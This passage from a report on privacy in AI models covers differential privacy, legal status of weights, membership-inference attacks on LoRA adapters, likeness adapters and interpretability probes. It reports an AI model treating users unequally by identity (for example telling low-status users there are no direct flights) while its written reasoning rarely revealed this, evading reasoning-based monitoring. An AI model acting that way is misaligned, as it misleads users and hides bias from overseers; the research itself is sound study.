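| Completing everyday descriptions (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Correct claims in articles on science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |
| Correct claims in articles on AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |

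Privacy may not explain the whole gap, because Gemma 3 also has a newer design. Gemma 2, which trained on the same mixture of data as VaultGemma, got about 50% of its science claims right, but the version that Ramesh and colleagues tested has twice as many weights as VaultGemma. VaultGemma scored about the same as GPT-2 on science, even though Wikipedia's editors created the science articles after GPT-2's release and VaultGemma's training data probably included them.

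Developers can limit differential privacy to the fine-tuning of an existing model, which costs less. Ramesh and colleagues did this with GPT-J, an older open model. On articles about AI, the share of correct claims fell from 37.7% without privacy to 33.8% at an ε of 16 and 31.6% at an ε of 8. GPT-J had scored 32.9% before any fine-tuning, so fine-tuning at the stricter setting produced no measurable gain. Private fine-tuning also leaves the original training data unprotected. A hospital that fine-tuned a public model this way could promise its patients some privacy, but not the people described on the web pages used to train the original model.

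In another experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At an ε of 30, a fact had to appear 60 times in each pass, or 900 times in all. At an ε of 13 or less, the model learned none of them. These thresholds probably do not apply to large models, because VaultGemma learned some facts at an ε of 2 by spreading the noise over very large batches. But the experiment shows why the loss of useful knowledge is hard to avoid, since differential privacy limits the learning of a rare fact about malaria as much as a rare fact about Daniel.

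The models also tended to make something up when they had not learned a fact. Invented details in a discharge summary could be more dangerous to patients than a small risk of membership inference. The hospital might do better to leave names and rare details out of the training data, keep the weights on its own servers, and let the model look up each patient's record when a doctor needs it.

### Whether the weights are personal data

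Whether a language model contains personal data depends mainly on whether anyone can get the information out. The Hamburg authority argued in 2024 that a model holds no personal data because it holds only fragments of words, but the fragmentation isn't enough to show this. A text file also stores the name "Mia Müller" as separate numbers, one for each letter, and the name is still personal data because software can put the letters in the right order.

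The EDPB asked that question in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which it adopted that December at the request of the Irish authority. The board considers that personal data from the training set may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights, even if the weights look nothing like the original. Some models can never count as anonymous because their purpose is to supply such data, such as one fine-tuned on recordings of a person to imitate their voice. For any other model trained on personal data, the developer has to show that two things are insignificantly likely:

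- that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model;
- that someone could obtain such data through queries, whether or not they meant to.

Both conditions must hold for every person whose data the developer used, so a low average is not enough. Because the test depends on the means someone is reasonably likely to use, regulators may demand stronger evidence for a model that anyone can download than for one that only a company's employees can query. Trying known attacks on a model can show only that it resists those attacks. If the developer's documents do not show that its measures worked, the regulator can find that the developer breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

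Stalla-Bourdillon (2025), in *Identifiability, as a Data Risk*, traces the case law behind this approach. In *Breyer* (2016), the Court of Justice held that a visitor's internet address, recorded by a website operator, could be personal data because the operator had a legal way to get identifying information from the internet provider, which alone could link the address to a name. In *Scania* (2023), it held that vehicle numbers could be personal data for repairers who could link them to owners, and indirectly for the manufacturer that supplied them. By the same logic, a developer that publishes weights may be supplying personal data if people who download the weights can extract it, even if the developer has never tried to do so.

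Stalla-Bourdillon criticises the Court for concentrating on expected uses of data and paying too little attention to attackers who were never meant to have access. The EDPB does tell regulators to consider such attackers. This is essential for published weights, because a developer cannot know who will download them.

The EDPB's position is stronger than Hamburg's, because researchers have extracted personal details from models. But Hamburg's conclusion may be right in practice for most people in a large training set, whose details no known attack can recover. The EDPB's opinion does not make it easy to tell which people these are. A developer cannot test a model against every person mentioned on the web, so few developers of large models are likely to prove that theirs are anonymous. They can still comply with the GDPR by treating the model as personal data and justifying its use. The opinion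 also covers unlawfully trained models, which raise separate questions about unlearning.

Under Assembly Bill 1008, an amendment to California's privacy act in force since January 2025, personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". A system is therefore covered if it can output personal information, even if nobody has asked it to. The amendment contains no instructions for deleting one person's information from such a system.

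### Whether the weights are a copy

Courts have faced a similar question in copyright law. In a claim against Stability AI, the picture agency Getty Images argued that the company's image generator, Stable Diffusion, was an "infringing copy" of its photographs. In November 2025, the High Court in London rejected this argument because the model did not store or reproduce the photographs. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal.

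A week after the London ruling, the Munich Regional Court decided a claim against OpenAI by GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known songs in response to simple prompts. The court held that the models had memorised the lyrics and that this was itself a reproduction under copyright law, separate from the copies in ChatGPT's answers. The judgment was open to appeal.

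The same court went further in July 2026, in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court found four kinds of infringement: copying the songs for training in the United States, memorising them in the model in Germany, offering the model to the public, and producing the outputs. The judges compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards part of the original but still counts as a copy. The Munich Eye's *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA* reports that the court banned Suno from producing close imitations of six songs. Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026) adds that Suno must pay damages.

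The courts split partly because they had different evidence. GEMA could show ChatGPT producing lyrics, whereas the London judge worked from the finding that Stable Diffusion stored none of Getty's pictures. Both results fit a rule that weights contain a work if someone can extract it in recognisable form. But the courts also reasoned differently about what a model is, and a higher court may have to choose between their approaches.

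The Munich rulings support the EDPB's view that statistical weights can hold specific content, but copyright and privacy protect different things. Copyright covers the way something is expressed, not the underlying facts. If a model's output reveals Daniel's heart condition to a stranger in new wording, it may disclose his health data without copying anyone's text. Reproducing a song about nobody in particular raises a copyright problem but no privacy problem. Blocking word-for-word copying to satisfy a copyright judgment may therefore do little for privacy.

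### Testing the case for controlling only outputs

ICLE argues that privacy law should not regulate model weights. It says that models rarely memorise personal information and cause harm only when they disclose it. Most US federal privacy laws already work this way. The health privacy law HIPAA, for example, applies to doctors, insurers and their contractors when they use or disclose patients' information, and a general AI developer is usually none of these. ICLE warns that treating weights as a database would lead developers to restrict useful models for little gain in privacy.

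One strength of the argument is that weights on a developer's server do not harm anyone just by existing, and a developer who controls access can filter answers, limit queries and watch for extraction attempts. ICLE is also right to distinguish memorisation from invention. If a model generates a guess that a John Doe is a lawyer in Chicago, the guess may be wrong and even defamatory, but it does not prove that the weights contain anything about him.

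The evidence that memorisation is rare is weaker than ICLE suggests. ICLE calculates a rate of about 0.1% from an attack on GPT-2, also led by Carlini, that confirmed 604 memorised passages among more than 600,000 outputs. But the researchers checked only 1,800 of those outputs, which their attack had ranked as most likely to be memorised. About a third of these were memorised, and nobody knows how many of the rest were. ICLE also points out that the researchers needed the original web text to confirm a match, but a stalker could check an extracted phone number by calling it.

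ICLE lists addresses and phone numbers among the details models memorise most easily, and these can put someone in danger. Its definition of memorisation also leaves out membership inference, which means working out whether a particular record was in the training data. This omission matters much more for a model trained only on patients with a rare disease, where membership alone reveals the diagnosis, than for one trained on public web pages, where learning that a page was in the training set reveals almost nothing about Daniel.

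ICLE says that California's privacy act does not expressly treat weights as personal information, but ICLE does not discuss Assembly Bill 1008, which amended the act to cover systems that can output personal information. It would therefore be difficult to argue that the act applies to a model only after the model discloses personal information.

The output-only position is weakest when a developer publishes the weights. Anyone who downloads them can remove the filters and try to extract personal information as many times as they like, and the developer can neither see the outputs nor recall the file. The EDPB notes that measures aimed at a model's answers may do nothing to prevent direct extraction. Even the federal laws that ICLE describes regulate more than disclosure, since several also require companies to safeguard the data they hold. A duty to protect weights that can reproduce personal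 information would be consistent with those laws.

Output controls are therefore a reasonable main defence for a general model that stays on its developer's servers, provided the developer guards the weights as carefully as the personal details they can reproduce. Before publishing a model's weights, a developer should remove duplicated personal details from the training data and test the finished model with the kinds of prompt most likely to make it reproduce personal details. If the training data consists of medical records, the developer should either keep the weights private or publish only a model trained with differential privacy for each patient.

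## Adapters fine-tuned on a person or a small dataset

An adapter is much easier to trace to its source than a general model's weights. Maria's adapter for drawing Daniel was trained on forty photographs of him, and a hospital's adapter might be trained on the notes of a few thousand patients. The owner can easily delete an adapter without changing the larger model, but can also easily send it to a stranger.

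### How low-rank adaptation works

Low-rank adaptation leaves a grid of weights, W, as it is and adds a correction:

W' = W + AB

If W has d rows and k columns, A has d rows and r columns, and B has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, and it is usually small. At a rank of 1, A is a single column and B a single row. If A contains 1, 2 and 0, and B contains 0.1, 0 and 0.3, multiplying every entry of A by every entry of B gives nine corrections:

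| | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| **2** | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Six trained numbers produce nine corrections, and larger grids need proportionally fewer trained numbers. A rank-8 adapter for the 4,096 by 4,096 grid described earlier needs only 0.4% as many numbers as the grid. Every row of the correction must be a mixture of the same eight rows, which limits how the adapter can change the model, but it can still teach the model a task, a drawing style or a face.

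Suppose a model has 7 billion weights and an adapter corrects 128 grids of this size. At two bytes per number, the model takes up 14 gigabytes and the adapter about 17 megabytes, which is small enough to email. Training an adapter also takes less memory. *LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) puts the requirement for a model of this size at 60 gigabytes when training adjusts every weight and 16 gigabytes with LoRA. By the end of 2023, the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 12,000 LoRA models.

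Because W never changes, everything the model learns from the new data ends up in A and B. *Benchmark Leakage Trap* (2026) relied on this to study how leaked test data affects a model's scores, training adapters on the leaked data and comparing the results with the untouched base model.

This separation lets a company that has to erase a dataset simply delete the adapter made from it and keep the original model, whereas Everalbum lost whole models. Adding the correction to the weights and publishing only W' does not hide the adapter, because anyone with the public base model can subtract W and recover AB, apart from rounding errors. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) points out that the separation also creates a security risk, because people can train, share or modify adapters independently of the model.

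### Using the base model to find training records

An adapter changes few numbers, and some earlier researchers had concluded that LoRA resists membership inference. Ran and colleagues tested this with fifteen attacks on adapters for three open language models (GPT-2 XL, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2 7B). They trained the adapters on 10,000 news articles, 10,000 chatbot conversations or 8,000 medical exam questions. The attacks had to distinguish 512 training records from 512 that were not used in training.

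The attacker has the published adapter and its base model but knows nothing about the training data. The likelihood-ratio attack described earlier needs many reference models to estimate how predictable each record is. Here the attacker already has one reference, the base model, because the adapter works only with that model and the publisher normally names it.

For example, fine-tuning might lower a model's average error from 0.5 to 0.4 on a stock phrase, and from 3.0 to 2.2 on an unusual sentence from a patient's notes. An attacker who looked only at the fine-tuned model would pick the stock phrase as more likely to have been in the fine-tuning data, because its error is lower. But the patient's sentence is the better candidate, because its error fell by 0.8, compared with 0.1 for the phrase.

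The table shows AUC scores for Llama-2 after three passes through the data, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Attack | News | Conversations | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the fine-tuned model | 0.648 | 0.530 | 0.600 |
| Error compared with the base model's | 0.705 | 0.583 | 0.609 |
| Best attack without the base model | 0.735 | 0.687 | 0.689 |
| Best attack with the base model | 0.765 | 0.721 | 0.775 |

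The best attack focuses on the words to which the model gave the lowest probability. It scores higher than Hayes and colleagues did on models trained once on web text, even though they used many more reference models.

Training for longer made the adapters much easier to attack. After ten passes over the training data, the best attack AUC approached 1 for some adapters, especially those for Llama-2. By then the adapters had become worse at predicting new text. A careful developer would have stopped earlier for that reason, but a small clinic or a hobbyist with few records might not check for it.

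These scores do not measure how many patients an attacker could identify with few false alarms, because the candidates were exam questions rather than patient records, and half of them were in the training data.

### Defences that worked

Ran and colleagues tried four defences on Llama-2. The table gives the best AUC that any attack achieved against three of them.

| Defence | News | Conversations | Medical questions |
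|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.765 | 0.721 | 0.775 |
| Penalising large weights (weight decay) | 0.766 | 0.721 | 0.777 |
| Leaving two types of layer out of the adapter | 0.620 | 0.628 | 0.654 |
| Differential privacy, ε of 10 | 0.539 | 0.525 | 0.527 |

Weight decay made no difference. Leaving out the two layer types that contributed most to the leak helped considerably. Quality fell little on news and conversations and moderately on medical questions. The fourth defence, dropout, randomly switches off part of the adapter at each training step. At a rate of 95%, it gave about as much protection as leaving out the layers, and the models still performed well.

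With differential privacy, every attack did little better than guessing. But at an ε of 10, the model's error on new text rose by 11% for news, 4% for conversations and 15% for medical questions, and training took 7 to 31 times as long. Ran and colleagues call this impractical.

That judgement seems too strong for a hospital that wants to share an adapter trained on patients. Adapters take little compute to train, so even eleven times as much may be acceptable. The hospital should also choose a smaller ε. With an ε of 10, one record can make a result about 22,000 times as likely, so the formal guarantee is weak even though these attacks failed. An ε of 1 gives a much stronger guarantee, and the error on medical questions rose by 19% instead of 15%. If the hospital cannot accept that increase, it can use dropout and keep the adapter on its own servers.

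### What later work has added

*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) presents an attack that examines the places where a fine-tuned model predicts the wrong word. The attack achieved an AUC of 0.771 against a Llama-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. The paper reports that the choice of fine-tuning method dramatically affects privacy, but its experiments used LoRA only at rank 16, so they don't show whether a smaller adapter is safer.

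*Bayesian Low-Rank Posteriors for Scalable Membership Inference* (2026) extends the threat to models that handle both pictures and text, which organisations often fine-tune on small, sensitive datasets. Its method estimates the range of adapters that training could have produced, so the attacker does not have to train hundreds of reference models. If such methods work well, the heavy computation required for the likelihood-ratio attack will do little to protect adapters.

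An adapter can also reveal what kind of data it was trained on. In *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026), a simple classifier identified the subject area of the training data for adapters built on one base model, including adapters trained on datasets the classifier had never seen. It worked better with the model's activations or generated text than with statistics about the adapter's weights. Text alone was enough, so the method can work without access to the adapter file. A company that deleted its training data and published an unlabelled adapter might still reveal that it had used legal or medical records, for example.

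### Adapters that reproduce a person

Membership inference matters little for Maria's adapter, because its purpose already reveals whose photographs she used. The danger is that people can use it to make images of Daniel in scenes that never happened, including sexual ones, even though each of the forty photographs may be lawful and harmless and he may have posted some of them himself.

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, measured how many such files were publicly available. They first collected every model on the sharing site Civitai that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity", from the site's launch in November 2022 to December 2024. They found 34,439 models, with 14.9 million downloads in total. Uploaders had tagged 80% of the models as LoRA adapters.

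Hawkins and colleagues then looked more closely at 15,349 models from the popular image generator families Stable Diffusion and Flux, hosted on Civitai and Hugging Face. They left out rarely downloaded models and judged from names and descriptions whether each one was meant to depict a real person. About 2,080 were (1,884 on Civitai and 197 on Hugging Face), and 96% of those depicted women.

Not all the people depicted were famous. More than 1,000 of the "Celebrity" models had tags referring to Instagram, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers there. About 14.5% had the tag "sexy". The researchers found no mention of consent in the descriptions they examined.

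For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues did not generate any images, so they could not measure how realistic or sexual the results were. Some uploaders may have mistagged their models, and a download does not prove that anyone made a harmful picture. But the count omits files that people never shared or shared only privately, and one downloaded model can produce any number of images.

The study covered only pictures, but voice recordings raise the same problem. A few public recordings can be harmless until someone uses them to imitate the speaker. The EDPB's view that a model fine-tuned to copy a voice can never be anonymous should also apply to an adapter that reproduces a face.

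The GDPR's stricter rules for biometric data apply less clearly to likeness adapters, because those rules cover data used to identify people, and Maria's adapter depicts Daniel, whose identity she already knows. The adapter would still be ordinary personal data. If she published it, she probably could no longer rely on the exemption for personal and household activity, and Daniel could ask the hosting site to remove it.

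### Hosting sites' rules

When Hawkins and colleagues did their study, Hugging Face prohibited content published without the explicit consent of the people it represented. The researchers still found 197 models there, which suggests that Hugging Face mostly waited for complaints before enforcing this rule. Civitai prohibited sexual or suggestive portrayals of real people but did not clearly prohibit models that could produce them, so an uploader could comply by choosing modest example pictures. In May 2025, Civitai banned all models of real people.

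Enforcement can work when a site looks for violations itself. Civitai also banned photorealistic depictions of children, and the researchers found no models designed to produce them. The site reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material.

Hawkins and colleagues propose that sites require evidence of consent before hosting a model of a person. Unlike a complete ban, this would let an actor license their likeness, or let Daniel agree to Maria's project. It would also make the uploader responsible for showing consent, whereas under a complaint system Daniel has to find the file before he can object. But a site would have to check that the evidence was genuine, and uploaders could still disguise whom a model depicts.

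### Criminal law that covers the file

A file of weights contains no pictures, so a law against possessing or sharing pictures may not cover it. The UK has closed part of this gap with the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a "thing" made for creating child sexual abuse images. The definition of "thing" includes programs, services and information in electronic form, so it can cover an adapter. Another section of the Act applies to tools for creating fake intimate images.

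| | Child sexual abuse image generators | Fake intimate image generators |
|---|---|---|
| Making, adapting or supplying one | Offence | Offence |
| Possessing one | Offence | Not covered |
| Maximum prison sentence | 5 years | 3 years |
| Status | Not yet in force on 25 August 2026 | In force since 29 June 2026 |

The government's online text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked the child abuse provision as "prospective" on that August date, meaning Parliament had passed it but it was not yet in force. The charity Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) found more AI-generated child sexual abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The Home Office published police guidance on the offence already in force, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators*, on 15 October 2026.

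For fake intimate images, the test is whether a reasonable person would think the defendant made or supplied the tool to create them. An adapter of Daniel's face with sexual tags would probably meet this test, but Maria's adapter for birthday cards would not. A face adapter with no sexual label is harder to judge, because its maker can deny that purpose even if many people download it to make such images. Hawkins and colleagues already suspected that some uploaders were disguising the purpose of their models to comply with site rules, and a criminal penalty gives uploaders a stronger reason to do so.

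Neither offence applies to a hosting site that did not know what a user had uploaded, if it promptly removes the file once it finds out. This is fair to sites that hold millions of files, but it gives them more reason to answer complaints than to search for such files themselves. The two offences also cover only images, so someone who cloned Daniel's voice to deceive his bank would have to be prosecuted for the fraud.

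### If anyone can remake the file

The main objection to controlling adapters is that people can easily replace them. Hawkins and colleagues found uploaders who had trained adapters on as few as 20 pictures, and a tutorial that advertised a training time of 15 minutes. Removing an adapter from a website does not delete the copies people have downloaded or the photographs used to train it.

But the Civitai figures suggest that most users rely on someone else to make the file. Only 2,804 accounts uploaded the 34,439 models, with an average of more than 5,000 downloads per uploader. About half of these accounts uploaded one model each. The other half uploaded 96% of the models, including one account that uploaded 975. Removing files and banning repeat uploaders could therefore affect many people, although far fewer would be needed to rebuild the supply. Some people would move to private groups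 or smaller sites, where fewer would find the files by accident.

This argument is strongest for celebrities. Anyone who wants to humiliate Daniel probably knows him, and may have to make the adapter because no website offers one. Rules for hosting sites would not help him much. The offence of making a generator could apply, as could the UK's offence of creating a fake intimate image of an adult or asking someone else to create one. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* brought the second offence into force on 6 February 2026. That offence applies whatever tool the person used, so it does not matter how quickly they could make another adapter.

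Controls on the output often start after the harm. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) describes a new duty to take down intimate images within 48 hours. That can limit how far a picture spreads, but Daniel's colleagues may already have seen it. He may also never learn about pictures that people share privately.

Developers of base models can act earlier, by removing sexual images from the training data or adding filters before release. Testing whether a model can generate child abuse images requires legal protection, because a successful test could produce illegal images. In *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, the UK government announced powers to authorise developers and charities such as the IWF to carry out these tests. A company that runs its model only on its own servers can keep its filters in place and refuse to train adapters on a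 person's likeness without that person's consent.

These measures are much weaker once a developer publishes the weights, because fine-tuning can restore what the developer left out. Uploads of likeness models to Civitai jumped in August 2024, when Flux came out, and by December 44% of new Flux adapters there depicted real people. Changes to base models can therefore reduce the harm from future releases but not from those already in use.

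For public collections of likeness adapters, the best place to start is with controls at the hosting sites, because controls at a few sites can cover millions of downloads without restricting ordinary photographs or adapters that depict nobody. Adapters that people make privately to target someone they know are mainly a matter for the criminal law. The UK's choice to punish making a generator of sexual images, as well as making the images, is sensible because police who find the adapter on a suspect's computer may be able to act before any image reaches other people.

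## What language models represent internally about particular people

An adapter stores everything it learns about Daniel in one small file. A general language model has no such file, but it can represent him in two ways. Its weights may store facts about him as a named person, which it can retrieve when anyone types his name. When he uses the model himself, its activations may also represent inferences about him, such as his age or income, even if the training data never mentioned him.

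Researchers can now find some of these representations and change them. If this worked reliably, a developer could remove Daniel's phone number from a model, or stop a chatbot from acting on his income, without changing any source data.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A single number in a model's activations rarely has a clear meaning, because the model uses the same number for many purposes. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features, which people can often interpret.

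1. The encoder turns the activation vector, x, into a much longer list of scores, one for each possible feature. Two thousand numbers might become 16,000.
2. The software sets every score below a threshold to zero, so that only a small share of the features remain active.
3. The decoder holds one direction, d, for each feature. It multiplies each direction by its score, a, and adds the results to a fixed offset, b.

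x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Training reduces the difference between this sum and the original vector, and also penalises the number of active features. The autoencoder learns its features without labels, and researchers name each one afterwards by reading the text that activates it. They can then test what a feature does by steering, which is adding some amount of the feature's direction to the activations as the model runs.

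### Features for names that a model knows

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to study how Google's Gemma 2 models handle familiar and unfamiliar names. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They looked for features that were active on one group of names but rarely on the other.

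The best features were in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of name. One was active on "LeBron James" and "Michael Jordan", and another on the invented player "Wilson Brown" and the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

Ferrando and colleagues then asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown names. Without intervention, it declined to answer some of them. When they added the "unknown" direction, it declined almost every time, and it also refused to answer a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the "known" direction made refusals slightly rarer, and the model invented an answer about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1. To get these effects, the researchers had to add a vector about twice as long as the activation itself.

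In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, the model declines to answer questions about people, and features for familiar names suppress that default. When the researchers intervened to make the model treat an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin, as familiar, it answered that he played chess.

These features could help a developer choose whom to test a model for, since it cannot test for everyone mentioned on the web. The developer could run a long list of names through the model and look more closely at those that activate the "known" feature. It would first need to check the method on private individuals, because the only people in Ferrando and colleagues' tests were basketball players. The method would also flag anyone who shares a name with a celebrity.

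The "unknown" direction is a weak privacy control. A developer could add it whenever a question was about Daniel, and the model would probably decline to answer. But the facts would still be in the weights, and anyone who had downloaded the weights could run the model without adding the direction.

### Units and neurons tied to one person

In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI found individual units in CLIP, a model that links pictures with text, that each responded to a particular public figure in photographs, drawings and writing. The unit for Donald Trump also responded, more weakly, to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence. Switching off that unit would therefore have changed how CLIP handled pictures of other people too.

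In 2023, Xinwei Wu and colleagues identified the neurons that contributed most when a language model produced private details from its training data, such as names and phone numbers. Setting those neurons to zero reduced the leakage with little loss of general performance.

A fact can remain in a model after an edit that appears to delete it. Vaidehi Patil, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal used leading editing methods to delete facts from GPT-J, then recovered the "deleted" answer up to 38% of the time, which is far too often if the answer is someone's phone number. Some answers were still readable in the activations of middle layers, even though the model no longer gave them. The model gave others when the researchers rephrased the question.

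### Reading what a model infers about its user

The other kind of representation concerns the person typing. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examined it in Llama 2 Chat, an open model with 13 billion weights. The study used 13,900 conversations, written by language models, in which the user played a given role, such as an older adult or someone with a low income.

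They then trained probes to predict each attribute from the activations. Each probe multiplies the 5,120 activations in one layer by its own weights, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. To get a clear reading, they added an unfinished sentence to the conversation, "I think the gender of this user is", and used the activations at its last word.

The researchers changed what the model had inferred about the user by adding a probe's weights to the activations in ten layers. A second set of probes, trained on the end of the user's message, worked better for this. For each attribute, the researchers asked the model 30 questions under two opposite settings, such as male and female. They then had GPT-4 judge which answer went with which setting, a task that guessing would get right about half the time.

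| Attribute | Accuracy of the reading probe | GPT-4 correct, steering with the reading probe | GPT-4 correct, steering with the second probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 90% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 80% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 87% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 93% | 97% |

Some of the changes would matter to a customer. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot initially offered both direct and connecting flights. After the user's status was set to low, it replied that there were no direct flights.

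### How people reacted to seeing it

Chen and colleagues built a dashboard that showed these inferences beside the chat and let people correct them. They tested it with 19 people, most of them students or researchers. After six turns of conversation, the dashboard was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time, well below the probes' accuracy on invented users. Averaged over all turns, it was right 70% of the time for men and 59% for women.

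Participants rated their desire to see the information 6.1 out of 7 on average, although five described it as uncomfortable and seven raised privacy concerns. Some used the controls to look for bias. One man set his status to low, and the chatbot cut his ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days. Three people got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male.

The dashboard lets people correct an inference while it is affecting them, which access rights to a stored profile usually don't. As with the supermarket's conclusion about Daniel, correcting an inference discloses more information, and one participant pointed out that a poor person might not enjoy marking themselves as poor. Letting users set an attribute to "unknown" would avoid this.

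### Newer methods and newer models

Probes can be much more accurate in tests than in use. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) trained probes on several models and reached 100% accuracy in the first half of the layers. The users in their conversations were invented, and introduced themselves with or without stating their demographic group.

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes of this type also work on ordinary chats. They trained probes on prompts that began with an explicit cue about the user. Across Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and OLMo 3, the probes had F1 scores of 0.98 to 0.99 on similar prompts, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on real conversations. A company that tested such a probe only on invented prompts like these could badly overestimate how well it works on customers.

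Their own method trains on real conversations:

1. A language model answers multiple-choice questions about the user of a conversation, and the researchers record the probability it gives to each answer.
2. A small projection compresses the model's activations from that conversation into 128 numbers.
3. The researchers add these numbers, through a second projection, to a copy of the model that has not received the conversation, and ask it the same questions.
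4. Training adjusts both projections until the copy's answers match the original's.

The copy has no other source of information about the user, so the 128 numbers must contain whatever the model inferred. Probes on these numbers scored 0.66 to 0.68 on real conversations. These scores measure agreement with the model's own answers, which may be wrong about the user.

Steering with the numbers also gave more control. In Llama 3.1, it changed 78% of answers about the targeted attribute, compared with 21% for ordinary steering and 13% for a random direction. But it also changed 37% of answers about attributes the researchers had not targeted. Changing the model's estimate of the user's intentions affected how often it refused harmful requests, so these edits can affect safety as well as privacy.

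In all three models, the average of these numbers across the conversations corresponded to a middle-income European man. A control that deletes everything specific about a user may therefore leave a stereotype instead of a neutral starting point.

### Turning activations into sentences

A probe can find only the attributes its maker has listed. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a method that needs no such list. It trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description, which is scored by how accurate the rebuilt activation is. In tests on Claude models, the descriptions included traits such as a user's gender or occupation, which the user had not necessarily stated.

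An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in other languages. For one message that it answered in Russian, the descriptions showed that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker well before it replied. The message mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed this to champagne. The cause was faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with answers in the original language. An ordinary audit might have missed this representation because nobody had thought to build a probe for whether the model took a user writing in English to be a Russian speaker.

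The descriptions also contain false details. They are more reliable about a text's general theme than about names or quotations, and more reliable when a claim recurs across several neighbouring words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use them to suggest explanations, which they then test in other ways. That is sensible for an audit, but the descriptions would be a bad way to find out facts about a customer.

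### When the user is someone the model recognises

A model can combine its stored knowledge with inferences about the user. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, gives the model a logged-in user's email address. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) tested whether this affects the model's behaviour in *User awareness in frontier models*. They gave Claude the same tasks with 280 user identities, including well-known AI researchers, other celebrities and ordinary people.

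Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled specific achievements for 61% to 71% of the famous users when given their name and job. Most effects on behaviour were small. For example, when the user was a famous AI researcher, Claude Sonnet 5 was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had predicted.

The effects were larger for a few people. With borderline requests, Claude was 7.3 points less suspicious of Amanda Askell, who leads the training of its character, than of ordinary users, and 14 points more suspicious of the linguist Emily Bender. Chance may exaggerate these two figures, since they are among the most extreme of 280. But in a repeat of two of the other tests on 24 models, Askell's name also lowered the scores that at least 21 of them gave when grading answers.

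The written reasoning of the two Sonnet models mentioned a recognised user in only 118 of 14,066 trials. Checking the reasoning for signs of special treatment would have revealed almost nothing, so the researchers had to compare behaviour across users. The same problem could affect people with much less power than AI researchers, such as someone whose name a model associates with a crime they only reported on.

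### Whether a probe reads the person or their words

In a talk on the dashboard, its co-author Viegas (2024) asked whether a probe detects attributes of users or only of their words. If someone writes that they own a Rolls-Royce, the probe predicts that they are wealthy, but it could be responding either to the model's conclusion about the user or just to the name of an expensive car. If it responds only to the name, a control built on it would wrongly treat a chauffeur who mentions the car as wealthy.

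The tests on real conversations suggest that many probes respond mainly to wording. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026), a study of recommender systems, found similar evidence in how a language model represents written profiles of 1,500 users. The profiles formed clear groups in the model's activations, but these groups followed the profiles' vocabulary and matched the users' most-reviewed genres no better than chance.

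### Information that the model may not use

A probe can also find information that has no effect on the model's answers. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) showed this with grammar in the language model BERT. Probes for parts of speech work best in BERT's earlier layers, but erasing that information from one layer at a time changed the model's predictions little until layer 8 and harmed them most at layer 11. Using probe accuracy to choose where to intervene would therefore have led to the wrong layers.

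*Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) used probes to tell whether Llama 3.3 internally represented an answer as true or false. The probes' accuracy stayed at 86% to 87% regardless of the user's identity, but the model's answers changed with that identity. A monitor based on those probes would have missed the unequal treatment.

For this reason, a control should depend on an intervention that changes what the model does. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, ran such a test with film recommendations. They wrote pairs of conversations that differed only in hints about the user's race, gender or age, such as a mention of Kwanzaa, and asked five open models for five films. They measured how far the hints moved the activations. In the strongest case, this distance correlated at 0.87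 with the change in the recommendations.

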